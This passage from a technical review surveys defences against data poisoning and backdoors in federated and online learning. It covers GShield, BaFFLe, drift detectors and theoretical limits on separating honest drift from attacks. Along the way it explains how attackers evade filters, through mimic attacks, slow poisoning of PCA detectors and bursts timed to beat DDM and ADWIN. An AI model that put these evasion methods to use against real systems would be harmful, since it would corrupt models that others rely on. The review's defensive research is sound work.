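SparseFed limits each client's influence by clipping every update and then applying only the largest changes in the combined result. On CIFAR-10, it reduced a backdoor's success rate to 4.6 percent, from 100 percent with clipping alone, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 90 to 87 percent. The server doesn't have to decide which clients are malicious, so no honest client is wrongly excluded.

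### Learning what is normal

Instead of comparing clients only with each other, a server can compare them with earlier rounds. Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, assume that the opening rounds contain no attackers and use them to learn how honest updates behave. The server takes the last layer of each update, measures the cosine similarity between clients, and uses k-means to split the clients into two clusters. It treats the larger, denser cluster as honest and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its similarity scores. After the opening phase, it accepts a client with similarity score s only if

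|s − μ| / σ

is below a chosen cutoff.

The experiments used uneven data (α = 0.5) and 50 clients, with half of them taking part in each round. Between 5 and 25 percent of the clients were malicious and flipped the labels of one class. The table shows the percentage of the attacked class that the final model still recognised when 25 percent of clients were malicious and the opening phase lasted five rounds. Two of the other defences work on one parameter at a time. The median method takes the middle value, and the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging.

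| Data | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean | FLAME | GShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet traffic | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 76.8 |
| Network intrusions | 54.0 | 59.9 | 53.0 | 54.9 | 83.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80.5 | 83.5 | 88.8 | 85.0 | 92.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 86.8 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 87.3 | 97.9 |

GShield did best on all four datasets, but the attackers joined only after the opening phase, so the experiments never tested its main assumption. Tolpegin and colleagues found that poison confined to the first 75 of 200 rounds usually left no lasting damage, because later honest updates overwrote it. GShield would give attackers a new reason to join early. It never updates μ and σ after the opening phase, so the server would keep using any definition of normal behaviour they had helped to set.

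The same fixed baseline could make honest clients look suspicious if their data drifted later. Sameera and colleagues do not report how often GShield rejected honest clients. However, the server always excludes one of the two clusters in the opening phase, so it rejects some honest clients even when no client is malicious.

*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) introduces FedMAST, which scores 22 structural features of each update, along with six measures of how the updates change over time. It needs no trusted data. When a round looks suspicious, the server guards against learning from an attack by limiting the round's influence on the model and keeping it out of the history used to judge later rounds.

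A simpler signal is the training loss, a measure of how badly a model fits a client's data. Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, ask each client to report its loss ℓ in every round t. The server computes the relative change

Δₜ = |ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁| / (ℓₜ₋₁ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A very large change raises an alarm. So does a very small one, unless the loss is already low, because a client whose loss stays high may not be training at all. After an alarm, the server gives the client less weight for a fixed number of rounds, and restarts the count if another alarm occurs. This prevents an attacker from regaining full influence by behaving well for one round.

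The test used handwritten digits, 20 rounds and five clients, one of them malicious. Final accuracy was 84 percent with the defence and 41 percent without it. Federated averaging ignores reported losses, so the malicious client's false reports can't explain the damage on their own. The client presumably also sent harmful updates, which the paper does not describe. A larger weakness is that an attacker can report a loss that falls smoothly. An honest client whose data changed suddenly, such as a hospital at the start of an outbreak, could report a jump in loss and lose influence when its data was most useful.

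A server with its own test set can test each client's model itself instead of relying on the client's report. Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *BRFID* with three clients that trained random forests to detect network intrusions. When one client flipped some of its labels, its model's accuracy fell from 99.96 percent to 99.82 percent with 20 percent of labels flipped, 97.65 percent with 40 percent, and 84.33 percent with 60 percent. The 0.14-point drop at 20 percent would be hard to notice, since the three clients' models already differed by 0.07 points without an attack. These results come from a single run with few clients.

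### When the server cannot see individual updates

Almost all of these defences require the server to inspect each client's update, which creates a privacy problem. If an update shows that a client has an unusual number of Bs, it may also show how many of a hospital's patients have each diagnosis. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret list of random numbers. One client adds the list to its update and the other subtracts it. Each update then looks random to the server, but the random numbers cancel in the sum.

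The server can still compute the next global model, but it can't use Krum, FoolsGold, DeepSight, GShield or Tolpegin and colleagues' projection. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) checks the combined model instead. After each round, the server sends the new model and a history of accepted models to ten randomly chosen clients, who test them on their own labelled data. For each class, a client calculates two error rates: the fraction of its examples that belong to the class but that the model misclassifies, and the fraction that the model wrongly assigns to the class.

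With ten classes, the changes in these rates between one model and the next form a list of 20 numbers. The client scores how isolated the latest list is relative to its neighbours among the lists from earlier rounds. If it is more isolated than recent lists were, the client votes to reject the model. In the main tests, the server discarded the round and returned to the previous model if there were at least five votes to reject.

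Andreina and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, split among 100 clients, and on a set of handwritten characters, split among 3,550 clients. Client data was moderately uneven (α = 0.9). In each attack, one malicious client sent an enlarged update to replace the global model. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds.

With a history of 20 rounds, the voting clients caught every attack on both datasets. They wrongly rejected 2 to 3 percent of clean rounds on CIFAR-10 and none on the handwritten characters. When the server ran the same check alone on its own data, it rejected 11 to 19 percent of clean CIFAR-10 rounds. These results are encouraging, but each setting included only 15 poisoned updates. With a history of ten rounds, the method missed every attack on the handwritten characters, and with 30 it missed up to 60 percent of those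 on CIFAR-10.

An attacker who knows the method can adjust an update until it passes the test on the attacker's own data. But the attacker can't see other clients' data, and when clients and server voted together, they still caught every such attempt. Malicious clients can also vote dishonestly to protect a poisoned model or block a clean one. Because some honest clients misjudge models too, Andreina and colleagues estimate that the vote can tolerate at most three malicious clients out of ten.

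The method works poorly at the start of training, when even honest updates can change the error rates sharply. The researchers therefore tested it from about round 530 in one experiment, after leaving two earlier attacks unchecked. On CIFAR-10, those early backdoors faded within a round. Sending the history takes about 200 megabytes per selected client, although compression could reduce this to about 20.

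A later comparison, *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025), found BaFFLe's performance unstable. BaFFLe detected backdoors better in text classifiers than in image classifiers, where the attacks left errors on ordinary examples almost unchanged. Rejecting a round also discards the updates from every honest client in it, and the vote does not identify the attacker.

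Bhaskar and colleagues describe two newer methods that try to recover some information about individual clients. PEAR calculates similarities between encrypted updates and uses them to set each client's weight. FedGT uses group testing, which finds a few faulty items by testing items in batches.

In group testing, the server might arrange 100 clients in a grid of ten rows and ten columns. It sees only the combined update for each row and each column, and tests those 20 combined updates for poison. If one row and one column fail, the attacker is the client where they cross. Two attackers in different rows and columns would leave four suspects, two of them honest. Smaller groups would narrow the search, but each combined update would reveal more about the clients in it.

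## Why honest change sets off the same alarms

Label counts, outlier filters and comparisons between clients all measure how unusual something is, but not why. Honest participants also differ from one another, and some honest changes produce the same measurements as an attack. The table pairs five attacks with honest events that would set off the same check.

| Attack | Honest twin | Trace that both leave |
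|---|---|---|
| Flooding a class with examples | A real outbreak | The class's share rises within a few rounds |
| A backdoor that puts marked examples into one class | A new product variant | A second, tight cluster appears inside the class |
| Poison from a few compromised devices | A new scanner at one site | Most outliers come from one or two participants |
| Flipping the labels of one class to another | A revised labelling rule | Inputs that used to have one label arrive with another |
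| Fake accounts that all push the model towards one goal | Clinics with the same specialty | Several participants send very similar updates |

A product variant can have the same effect as a backdoor. Suppose a shoe company puts a red square logo on a new line of trainers. Photographs of them form a cluster within the shoe class, and the model may learn to classify anything with the logo as a shoe. An attacker seeking that result would add very similar pictures to the training data.

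Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García (2026) point out in *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* that hospitals with different or worn imaging equipment can damage a shared model, and they count this as unintentional poisoning. They define a client as drifted if its data distribution differs significantly from the weighted average of all the other clients' distributions. In practice, the server compares the clients' model weights. This check doesn't distinguish a worn scanner from sabotage, although they call for different responses. A worn scanner needs repair, while a new one may be producing the kind of image that every hospital will soon produce.

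Similar clinics are a problem for FoolsGold, the defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other. *FedNIA* (2025) notes that FoolsGold tends to flag honest participants, which makes the trained model worse.

### Two specialist clinics

In the ten-class example, two of the 200 participants sent 50 examples each, all falsely labelled B. Suppose instead that the two are clinics that treat only condition B and label every example correctly. The batch still contains 1,090 Bs and 990 examples of every other class. Chi-square is still 9.0, z for class B is still 3.0, and z for each clinic is about 21. Each clinic's 50 Bs are far above the alarm limit of 16.

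A better test on the same counts would not help, because the counts are identical. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a participant is an attacker are

odds after the count = odds before the count × P(50 Bs | attacker) / P(50 Bs | clinic)

A B-only clinic and an attacker who floods class B both send nothing but B with probability 1, so the count doesn't change the odds between them. If one new participant in 100 is such a clinic and one in 1,000 is such an attacker, then a participant with 50 Bs is ten times as likely to be a clinic as an attacker. The count still raises an alarm because it rules out most ordinary participants.

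Features may distinguish the clinics from the attackers if the clinics' patients are typical. The outlier filter in the earlier example flagged 60 of the attackers' hundred false Bs, but it should flag only about one of the clinics' hundred. However, specialists often treat unusual patients referred by other doctors. If the clinics see a rare form of B that looks unlike the common one, the filter could flag 60 of their examples too, and the top two participants would again supply 38 percent of all outliers. A model from before the clinics joined might also misclassify the rare form, so the gap between claimed and predicted labels would look like mislabelling. An expert would have to check some of the labels to tell whether they were false.

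If the company removes both clinics' data, it loses 100 of its 1,090 real Bs. Those are only 9 percent of the class, but they may be nearly every example of the rare form.

### Most flagged participants may be honest

Even a fairly accurate check can flag more honest participants than attackers, because there are so many more honest participants. Suppose a check detects 95 percent of attackers and has a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Among 200 participants, two of them attackers, it will flag on average 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 attackers and 0.05 × 198 = 9.9 honest participants. The share of flagged participants who are attackers is

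1.9 / (1.9 + 9.9) ≈ 16 percent

Even if the check caught every attacker, the share would rise only to 17 percent. Lowering the false alarm rate would help much more, raising the share to 49 percent at a rate of 1 percent and 91 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent. Such low rates are hard to reach when participants' data is uneven, as FLGuard's false alarms showed.

This calculation also assumes that the attackers are present. In a round without them, the check flags ten participants on average, all honest. If one round in 50 contains an attack, attackers make up less than 0.4 percent of everyone flagged over those 50 rounds. Automatically banning flagged participants would soon leave few honest ones.

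Requiring two checks to agree helps less when they tend to flag the same honest participants. If both had the same error rates and made their mistakes independently, they would jointly flag 1.8 attackers and 0.5 honest participants, so 78 percent of those flagged would be attackers. But the mistakes are not independent when honest data resembles an attack. A clinic with a rare form of B, for example, fails both the label count and the outlier test for the same reason. If the two checks always flagged the same participants, the second would add nothing, and the share would stay at 16 percent.

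### Experiments with drift and attacks together

Most experiments test drift or poisoning, not both. In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defense Against Byzantine Attacks and Concept Drift in IIoT*, Alhelou, Singh and Wang tested both together on small industrial devices. ("Byzantine" is the usual term for participants who may send anything.) The study, from the University of Essex and Zhejiang University, used a federated model that detects network intrusions. The model learns to reconstruct normal traffic and reports an intrusion when its reconstruction is poor.

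During development, the system checked for drift directly by comparing each client's data with reference data, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with a Bonferroni correction and a PSI threshold of 0.2. A client with drift trained for two extra passes over its recent data and received a weight proportional to 1 / (1 + its highest PSI). After a sudden drift in 40 percent of clients, these measures raised the model's F1 score from 0.689 to 0.819. F1 combines the fraction of alarms that are real intrusions with the fraction of intrusions that the model detects.

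The version that Alhelou and colleagues deployed has no separate test for drift. The server calculates the norm (size) of each client's weights and flags any client whose norm is more than one standard deviation above the average. If it flags anyone, it switches from averaging the clients' models to Krum, which keeps only one of them. Alhelou and colleagues consider it an advantage that this method filters outliers whether an attack or drift caused them.

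The test ran for four rounds on five Raspberry Pi computers. One client multiplied its update by ten, another reversed the signs in its update and also had sudden drift, a third had only gradual drift, and the other two were normal. The average F1 was 0.828, compared with 0.837 in a simulation without attacks or drift.

These scores measure how well the final model detects intrusions, not whether the server can tell an attacker from an honest client whose data has drifted, or whether the model learned anything from the drifted client. The server flagged two clients in the second round and one in each of the next two. The paper counts all of them as attackers but does not identify them. Reversing every sign in a list of numbers leaves its norm unchanged, so it is unclear how this check would catch the client that reversed signs, and one of the flagged clients may have been honest.

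A threshold of one standard deviation is also very low for five clients. If the norms of five honest clients followed a bell curve, at least one would exceed the threshold in about 80 to 90 percent of rounds. Even without an attack, the system would therefore use Krum in most rounds and discard four of the five models each time.

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, compared a drift detector's alarms with the positions of poisoned examples. They trained five classifiers on a stream of network traffic from household devices, and poisoned the stream by either flipping labels at random or adding noise of up to 10 percent of each feature's range. They then monitored the classifiers with the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), which raises an alarm when a model's errors start to occur closer together.

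Few drift alarms coincided with poisoned examples. With noise in 40 percent of the training examples, one classifier set off 24 alarms, only one of which matched a poisoned example. No alarm matched one in the label-flipping trials. Nwokoye and colleagues conclude that a drift alarm is not proof of poisoning.

The matches are hard to interpret, however. When 40 percent of examples are poisoned, about ten of 24 randomly timed alarms should fall on a poisoned example by chance. When every label is flipped, every alarm should match, yet the paper still reports no overlap. The alarm and poison positions may therefore refer to different sets of examples.

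The number of alarms is more informative. The next table shows it for the standard version of each classifier in the label-flipping trials.

| Classifier | No poison | 40% flipped | 100% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Adaptive random forest | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Streaming random patches | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Leveraging bagging | 0 | 15 | 10 |

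Three of the five classifiers set off 13 alarms on clean data, and none of those three set off more after the attack. The first classifier's scores suggest that it gave every example the most common label, since its accuracy of 94.2 percent and precision of 88.8 percent are exactly what that would produce. Such a model makes an error whenever an example of the rarer class arrives, so EDDM would be reacting to the natural order of the data. Flipping 40 percent of the labels would then not change the alarms as long as the model kept giving the same answer. Chance also had a large effect. In the noise trials, streaming random patches set off 13 alarms on clean data instead of two.

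### What filtering costs rare groups

False alarms mostly affect people whose data is unusual, and the model then gets worse for them. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Like Oil and Water*. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds, most of them against a matching background. The rarest group is water birds on land. The team tested EPIc, a defence that repeatedly removes examples that affect training unlike any others, and found that it removed rare examples along with poison. In one comparison, accuracy on the group the model classified least accurately was 41 percent when EPIc removed rare examples and 55 percent when the researchers kept them in.

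Mistaking poison for honest rare data is just as serious as the reverse. Some training methods try to help rare groups by giving more weight to examples that are hard to learn. Just Train Twice, for instance, trains one model, then repeats the examples it misclassified when training a second. In a Waterbirds test with a backdoor, the method selected 94.6 percent of the rarest group, 5.0 percent of the common groups and 98.5 percent of the poison. Across the experiments, giving poison more weight raised attack success by 15 to 97 percentage points.

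Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, no rule based on how badly a model fits an example can distinguish rare examples from poison. Combining the two kinds of method did not help. A strict filter removed so many rare examples that the second method had few left to use, and a lenient filter left poison for the second method to amplify.

A company can't avoid the problem by exempting rare groups from its filters. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved that an attacker can sometimes force any learning algorithm to produce a biased classifier, however much data it has. The possible bias is greater when a protected group is rare. *Fairis* (2026) describes attackers who make a model less fair while keeping its accuracy close to normal, so their updates fall within the range of honest ones. A filter based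 on distance could accept these updates and reject those of an honest clinic with unusual patients.

Some defences ignore rare classes even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients, making each class rarer than the one before. In the uneven version, the clients held different classes. In a separate test of a mimic attack, five of 25 clients sent exact copies of one honest client's updates. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

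| Rule for combining updates | No attack, even data | No attack, uneven data | Mimic attack, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.8 | 98.8 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 37.3 |
| Median of each parameter | 97.7 | 80.4 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 |

Without an attack, the three rules in the middle of the table did worse than plain averaging on uneven data because the resulting models learned only the two or three most common classes. For example, if 50 clients send +1 and 51 send −1, the average is close to 0, but the median is −1. A rule that selects a typical client would ignore almost half of them. Centred clipping avoids this by limiting how far each update can move the result from a starting estimate, so every client keeps some influence. However, the right limit depends on how much honest clients differ.

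The mimic attack exploits the same weakness. Malicious clients send exact copies of one honest client's updates, which makes that client look more typical than it is, so the content of any single update can't reveal the attack. A search for duplicates could find the copies, but no one could tell from their content which client sent the original.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server shuffles the clients, averages their updates in pairs, and applies one of the rules to the averages. Without an attack, this raised the median's accuracy from 80.4 to 95.6 percent. The averages differ less than single clients' updates do, but one attacker can corrupt a pair's average, so the malicious share may double. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that an unlucky shuffle may not reduce the differences at all, and that attackers can do the most harm in those rounds.

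### Backdoors as ordinary features

A better filter might not avoid these failures. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. They support this with examples, not a formal proof. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The trained model then tended to classify other things as cats if they had hats on. Every label was still correct, and cats in hats are unusual but plausible.

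An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the picture as a tennis ball. Researchers have found that adding antlers can likewise make a CIFAR-10 model classify a picture as a deer. A method that removed every feature with this effect would also remove the antlers.

Every defence therefore depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned and clean feature vectors are far enough apart to separate. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poison makes the model less accurate on clean data. Some guarantee that no attack below a certain size can succeed, but they assume that the model does not need features that appear in only a few examples. Such features often matter for accuracy, so keeping the model useful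 limits these guarantees to small attacks.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption: that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on examples with a certain feature after training on k such examples. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the improvement from one more example. If the trigger is sufficiently stronger than any other feature with the same number of examples, and a linear approximation of training is accurate enough, the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. Solving that problem exactly is too slow, so the team used an approximate search.

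For most of their eight test attacks, the researchers estimated strength by training 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. In one test, 1.5 percent of the images contained a backdoor, and accuracy on images with the trigger was 19.9 percent. Removing the highest-scoring tenth of the data and retraining the model raised this accuracy to 85.1 percent. Spectral signatures raised it only to 31.0 percent, and activation clustering had no effect.

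The assumption failed at first in a test with 5 percent poison. Half of the poisoned images were more than enough to create the backdoor, so adding one more made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30 percent of the data solved the problem.

Even a clean dataset has a strongest feature. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, which is a strong feature because a few more pictures of it quickly improve the model. An operator who used the method without knowing whether an attack had occurred could remove such a breed from the data. In the tests, which always included an attack, accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.5 to 3.5 points.

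### Limits that more data cannot remove

Uncertainty about which participants are malicious makes estimates from their data uncertain too. Suppose the company knows that exactly two of its 200 participants are malicious, and it wants to estimate B's share among the other 198. Each participant has sent 50 examples. Two sent only Bs, and the rest sent five Bs each. If those two are the attackers, the honest share of B is 10 percent. If they are honest clinics, the attackers are among the participants who sent normal data, and the honest share is 1,080 out of 9,900, or 10.9 percent.

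The company receives the same batch either way, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.45 percentage points in one of the two cases. Repeating the round would not help if everyone behaved the same way again. Proofs of these limits generally construct two situations that produce identical data but have different right answers.

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, applied it to the problem of estimating how often each class occurs. Each source supplies k examples. A fraction ε of the sources may send anything, and the rest draw their examples from distributions within a distance η of the one that the company wants to learn. The distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of classes. No algorithm can reliably achieve an error smaller than about

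η + ε / √k

even with infinitely many sources.

The second term shows why it helps to keep each source's examples together. In an honest batch of k examples, the class shares vary by chance in proportion to 1/√k. Malicious sources can hide a shift of about that size, but larger shifts start to stand out. Because malicious sources are only a fraction ε of all sources, their hidden effect on the total is about ε/√k. With 1 percent malicious sources and identical honest ones, the exact lower limit on the error in a class's share is 0.35 percentage points for one example per source and 0.05 points for 50. These figures are for a hard case with two almost equally common classes.

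More examples per source do not reduce η. A clinic that sees only B is at a distance of 0.9 from a distribution in which all ten classes are equally common. Setting η to 0.9 to include the clinics would make the bound useless. The company could instead set η close to 0 and count the clinics among the sources that may send anything. It could then estimate the other participants' distribution well, but it would be treating the clinics like attackers in its guarantee.

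Qiao and Valiant also give an algorithm that achieves the bound up to a constant factor. Their proof covers cases where fewer than one source in 900 is malicious. The number of sources the algorithm needs grows as (n + k) / ε², where n is the number of classes and k is the number of examples per source. For ten classes, 50 examples per source and ε = 0.001, that is about 60 million sources, up to a constant factor. The running time also grows exponentially with the number of classes, according to *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019). Later methods are much faster and nearly as accurate. They multiply the second term of the bound by only √log(1/ε), according to *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020).

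The corresponding limits for federated learning concern gradients, the lists of numbers that show how each client's data would change the model. Let δ be the malicious share of clients and ζ² the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm ends with an error of at least the order of

δζ² / μ

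where μ describes how steeply the loss rises away from the best model. More training does not reduce this error. The server can't know whether a strange update is an attack or a valuable source of specialised data, so the limit grows with both the number of attackers and the differences between honest clients. It falls to zero if there are no attackers or if all honest clients have the same gradient.

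The clinic example follows the same pattern. The unavoidable squared error in B's share is 0.0045², or about 0.00002. If the two B-only participants are clinics, B's share has a variance of 0.0081 among honest participants. Multiplying that variance by the malicious share of 0.01 gives about 0.00008, four times the squared error.

This bound measures client differences by a single maximum, ζ². Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that no such maximum exists even for some simple problems, because clients can disagree more as the model moves further from a good solution. They therefore assume that

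average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G² + B²‖g‖²

where gᵢ is the gradient of honest client i and g is the honest average. Here B is a number that describes how fast disagreement grows, not a class, and G² is the disagreement that remains at the best model. If f of n clients are malicious, learning with any guarantee requires

f / n < 1 / (2 + B²)

and the error is at least

(1 / 8μ) × G² × f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

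An algorithm could in principle tolerate any malicious minority when B is 0, but the limit falls to one quarter of clients when B² is 2. The error also rises steeply as the malicious share approaches that limit. With 200 clients and B² = 2, the last fraction in the formula rises from about 0.01 with two attackers to 1 with 40.

Allouah and colleagues found a similar limit in an experiment. They gave each of ten honest clients handwritten digits from only one class, then added between one and nine attackers who reversed the signs of their gradients. They tested Krum, two kinds of median and the trimmed mean, each after a step that averages similar updates. All four failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious.

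Useful learning is still possible below the limit. Allouah and colleagues proved that a robust form of gradient descent can reach an error of the same order as their lower bound, although the known rules for combining updates tolerate somewhat fewer attackers than the theoretical maximum.

Karimireddy and colleagues show that the error can disappear if one model is flexible enough to fit every honest client's data, because all the honest gradients then shrink to zero at the best solution and G² is 0. This works only if the malicious share is small enough compared with 1/B². A clinic's correct Bs need not conflict with anyone else's data, so its updates should fade as the model learns to recognise them. An attacker who labels ordinary Cs as B contradicts the honest clients' data, so those updates should increasingly stand out. But a backdoor doesn't conflict with honest data that never contains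 the trigger. A flexible model can fit the backdoor too, and the attacker's updates then fade just as the clinic's do.

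## Using the timing of a change to tell drift from attack

An attack and natural drift can produce the same data, but at different speeds. In joint guidance from May, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and partner agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand recommend continuously monitoring a model's accuracy and checking how quickly it changes. Slow, gradual changes are more likely to come from natural drift, but if the changes are abrupt and dramatic, "it is more likely that an actor is trying to compromise the model".

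The agencies reason that attackers often want a large effect quickly, whereas drift usually starts with small losses of accuracy that grow if nobody updates the model. They cite no study to support the rule and don't define how fast a change must be to count as abrupt.

"More likely" could mean more likely than drift, or only more likely than after a slow change. These are very different claims if attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 in 100 noticeable changes is an attack, and that 80 percent of attacks but only 20 percent of honest changes are abrupt. The chance that an abrupt change is an attack is then

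0.8 × 0.01 / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 4 percent

With these invented figures, a slow change has about a 0.25 percent chance of being an attack. An abrupt change is about 15 times as likely to be one, but 96 percent of abrupt changes are still not attacks.

### Honest changes can be sudden

The agencies' list of causes of drift includes changes that can happen suddenly. One is a switch from miles to kilometres in the data pipeline, which makes every recorded distance 61 percent larger from one record to the next. Another is a new type of malware that was absent from an antivirus model's training data. A third is a merger between two companies, after which employees open files they never used before and a security system may mistake them for intruders.

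Korycki and Krawczyk add the example of a sensor network in which one sensor suddenly breaks. They also mention the COVID-19 pandemic, when models had to be updated daily with new information. An operator who treated every sudden change as an attack would have rejected the data most needed to update those models.

### How drift detectors respond to speed

Many monitoring programs already take timing into account. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which dates from 2004, tracks a classifier's errors. If pᵢ is the error rate after i examples, its standard deviation is

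sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / i)

The program records p_min and s_min, the values of pᵢ and sᵢ when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min. After a warning, it stores new examples and trains a replacement model on them. If it then declares drift, the replacement takes over.

Suppose the predictions of the model in the ten-class example differ from 10 percent of honest labels, and DDM has processed one clean batch of 10,000. Then s_min is 0.3 percentage points, and DDM declares drift when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches 10.9 percent. If the hundred false Bs arrive next, one after another, and the model's predictions differ from all their labels, DDM issues a warning at the 34th and declares drift at the 67th. The replacement model would then be trained on 34 examples, all false Bs.

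If the same hundred examples are spread evenly through the next batch, pᵢ + sᵢ rises only to about 10.7 percent, which is enough to trigger a warning but not to declare drift. Korycki and Krawczyk note that EDDM, the variant that tracks the gaps between errors, is more responsive to gradual changes but less sensitive to sudden ones.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, compares older data with newer data. It keeps a window of recent values, such as 1 for each error and 0 for each correct answer, and considers every way of cutting the window into an older part of n₀ values and a newer part of n₁. In its simplest version, it declares drift if the averages of the two parts differ by more than

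ε = √(ln(4n / δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n is the total number of values, and δ controls the false alarm rate. ADWIN then discards the older part, so the window shrinks after a change and grows while the data is stable.

With δ at 0.05, nine false Bs in a row would trigger an alarm, because ADWIN can compare those nine with everything before them. If the hundred false Bs were spread through the batch, the two batches' error rates would differ by 0.9 percentage points, far below the threshold of 3.8. Both detectors therefore declare drift when the poison arrives in a burst but not when it is spread out.

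DDM and ADWIN also help the attacker during the burst, because DDM trains a new model on the poison and ADWIN discards the clean data. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that existing detectors measure how different the new data is without examining what it contains.

### Poisoning a model slowly

An attacker can also spread poison over several rounds of retraining. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies a program that looks for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic to overwhelm it. The program uses principal component analysis to learn the main directions in which a network's traffic normally varies, and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic falls outside them. Every week it retrains on the previous week's data, after removing anything it flagged.

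The attacker adds extra traffic along one route during training, which makes large variations on that route look normal. A later flood along the same route is then harder to detect. The researchers tested this on data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) summarises the results of an attack in which the attacker could see only the traffic at the point where it entered the network. Adding an average of 10 percent to the traffic on the affected links for one week raised the share of floods that the program missed from 3.67 to 28 percent.

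The gradual version adds a little extra traffic at first and more each week. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, an earlier abstract by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), reports that increases of 5 percent a week over three weeks gave the attacker a 50 percent chance of evading detection. Huang and colleagues compare growth rates of 1, 2, 5 and 15 percent a week. The two faster rates made the program miss many more floods within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to do the same but were harder to notice.

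Removing flagged data before each retraining did not prevent this. Each week's extra traffic was only slightly greater than the previous week's, which the program had already learned to accept.

The multi-week tests in *ANTIDOTE* used simulated traffic with no natural drift from week to week. The real Abilene data changed so much that the program did not work consistently even without an attack. Rubinstein and colleagues explain that the program cannot distinguish harmless drift from poisoning under such conditions. They chose stable traffic because it should have been an easy case for the program, so its failure there is strong evidence of a weakness. But the tests can't show whether slow poisoning would have stood out from the ordinary drift of a real network.

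Their defence does not try to identify the cause of a change. It replaces the variance, which a few extreme values can inflate, with the median absolute deviation:

MAD = 1.486 × median of |rᵢ − median(r)|

The rᵢ are the measurements along one direction. A minority of extreme values has little effect on a median, so the poison has less influence on what the program learns. The defence, which also uses a more robust alarm threshold, made poisoning substantially less effective and hardly changed the error rates on clean data.

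The same problem can affect a monitor that counts labels. Suppose B's share in the ten-class example rises by 0.1 percentage points each round. A monitor that compares each batch only with the previous one gets an expected z of 0.24 each time. After nine rounds, B's share is 10.9 percent, and a comparison with the original 10 percent gives a z of 3.0. Comparing with a fixed reference therefore detects the accumulated change, but it would also raise an alarm over natural drift of the same size.

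### What forgetting costs

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how the number of points a detector stores affects the effort needed to poison it slowly. Their detector stores n points and accepts a new one if it lies within a distance r of their average. An accepted point can move that average by at most r / n.

If the detector never forgets, n grows with every point and the steps become smaller. Moving the centre by a distance of D × r then takes about

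n(e^D − 1)

points, where n is the number at the start. If the memory has a fixed size, the steps don't shrink, and in the simplest version the same move takes only D × n points. For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, moving the centre by five times r takes about 147,000 points with unlimited memory and 5,000 with fixed memory.

However, a detector that never forgets old data adapts poorly to natural changes. Forgetting lets a model follow slow drift, but it also makes slow poisoning easier.

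These calculations assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Kloft and Laskov also proved that the attacker's gain has a strict upper limit if they control only a fraction ν of it. The reason is that honest points keep pulling the centre back, and the pull gets stronger as the centre moves away. If the honest data does not drift and the detector accepts all of it, the two forces balance at a distance of

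r × ν / (1 − ν)

If all 200 participants send equal amounts of data, two attackers among them can move the centre by only about 1 percent of r, however long they continue. With 20 percent of the data, they could move it by a quarter of r. Capping each participant's share therefore restrains even a patient attacker, which a rule about abrupt changes cannot do. But the cap limits only the attacker's own shift, and honest drift in the same direction would add to it.

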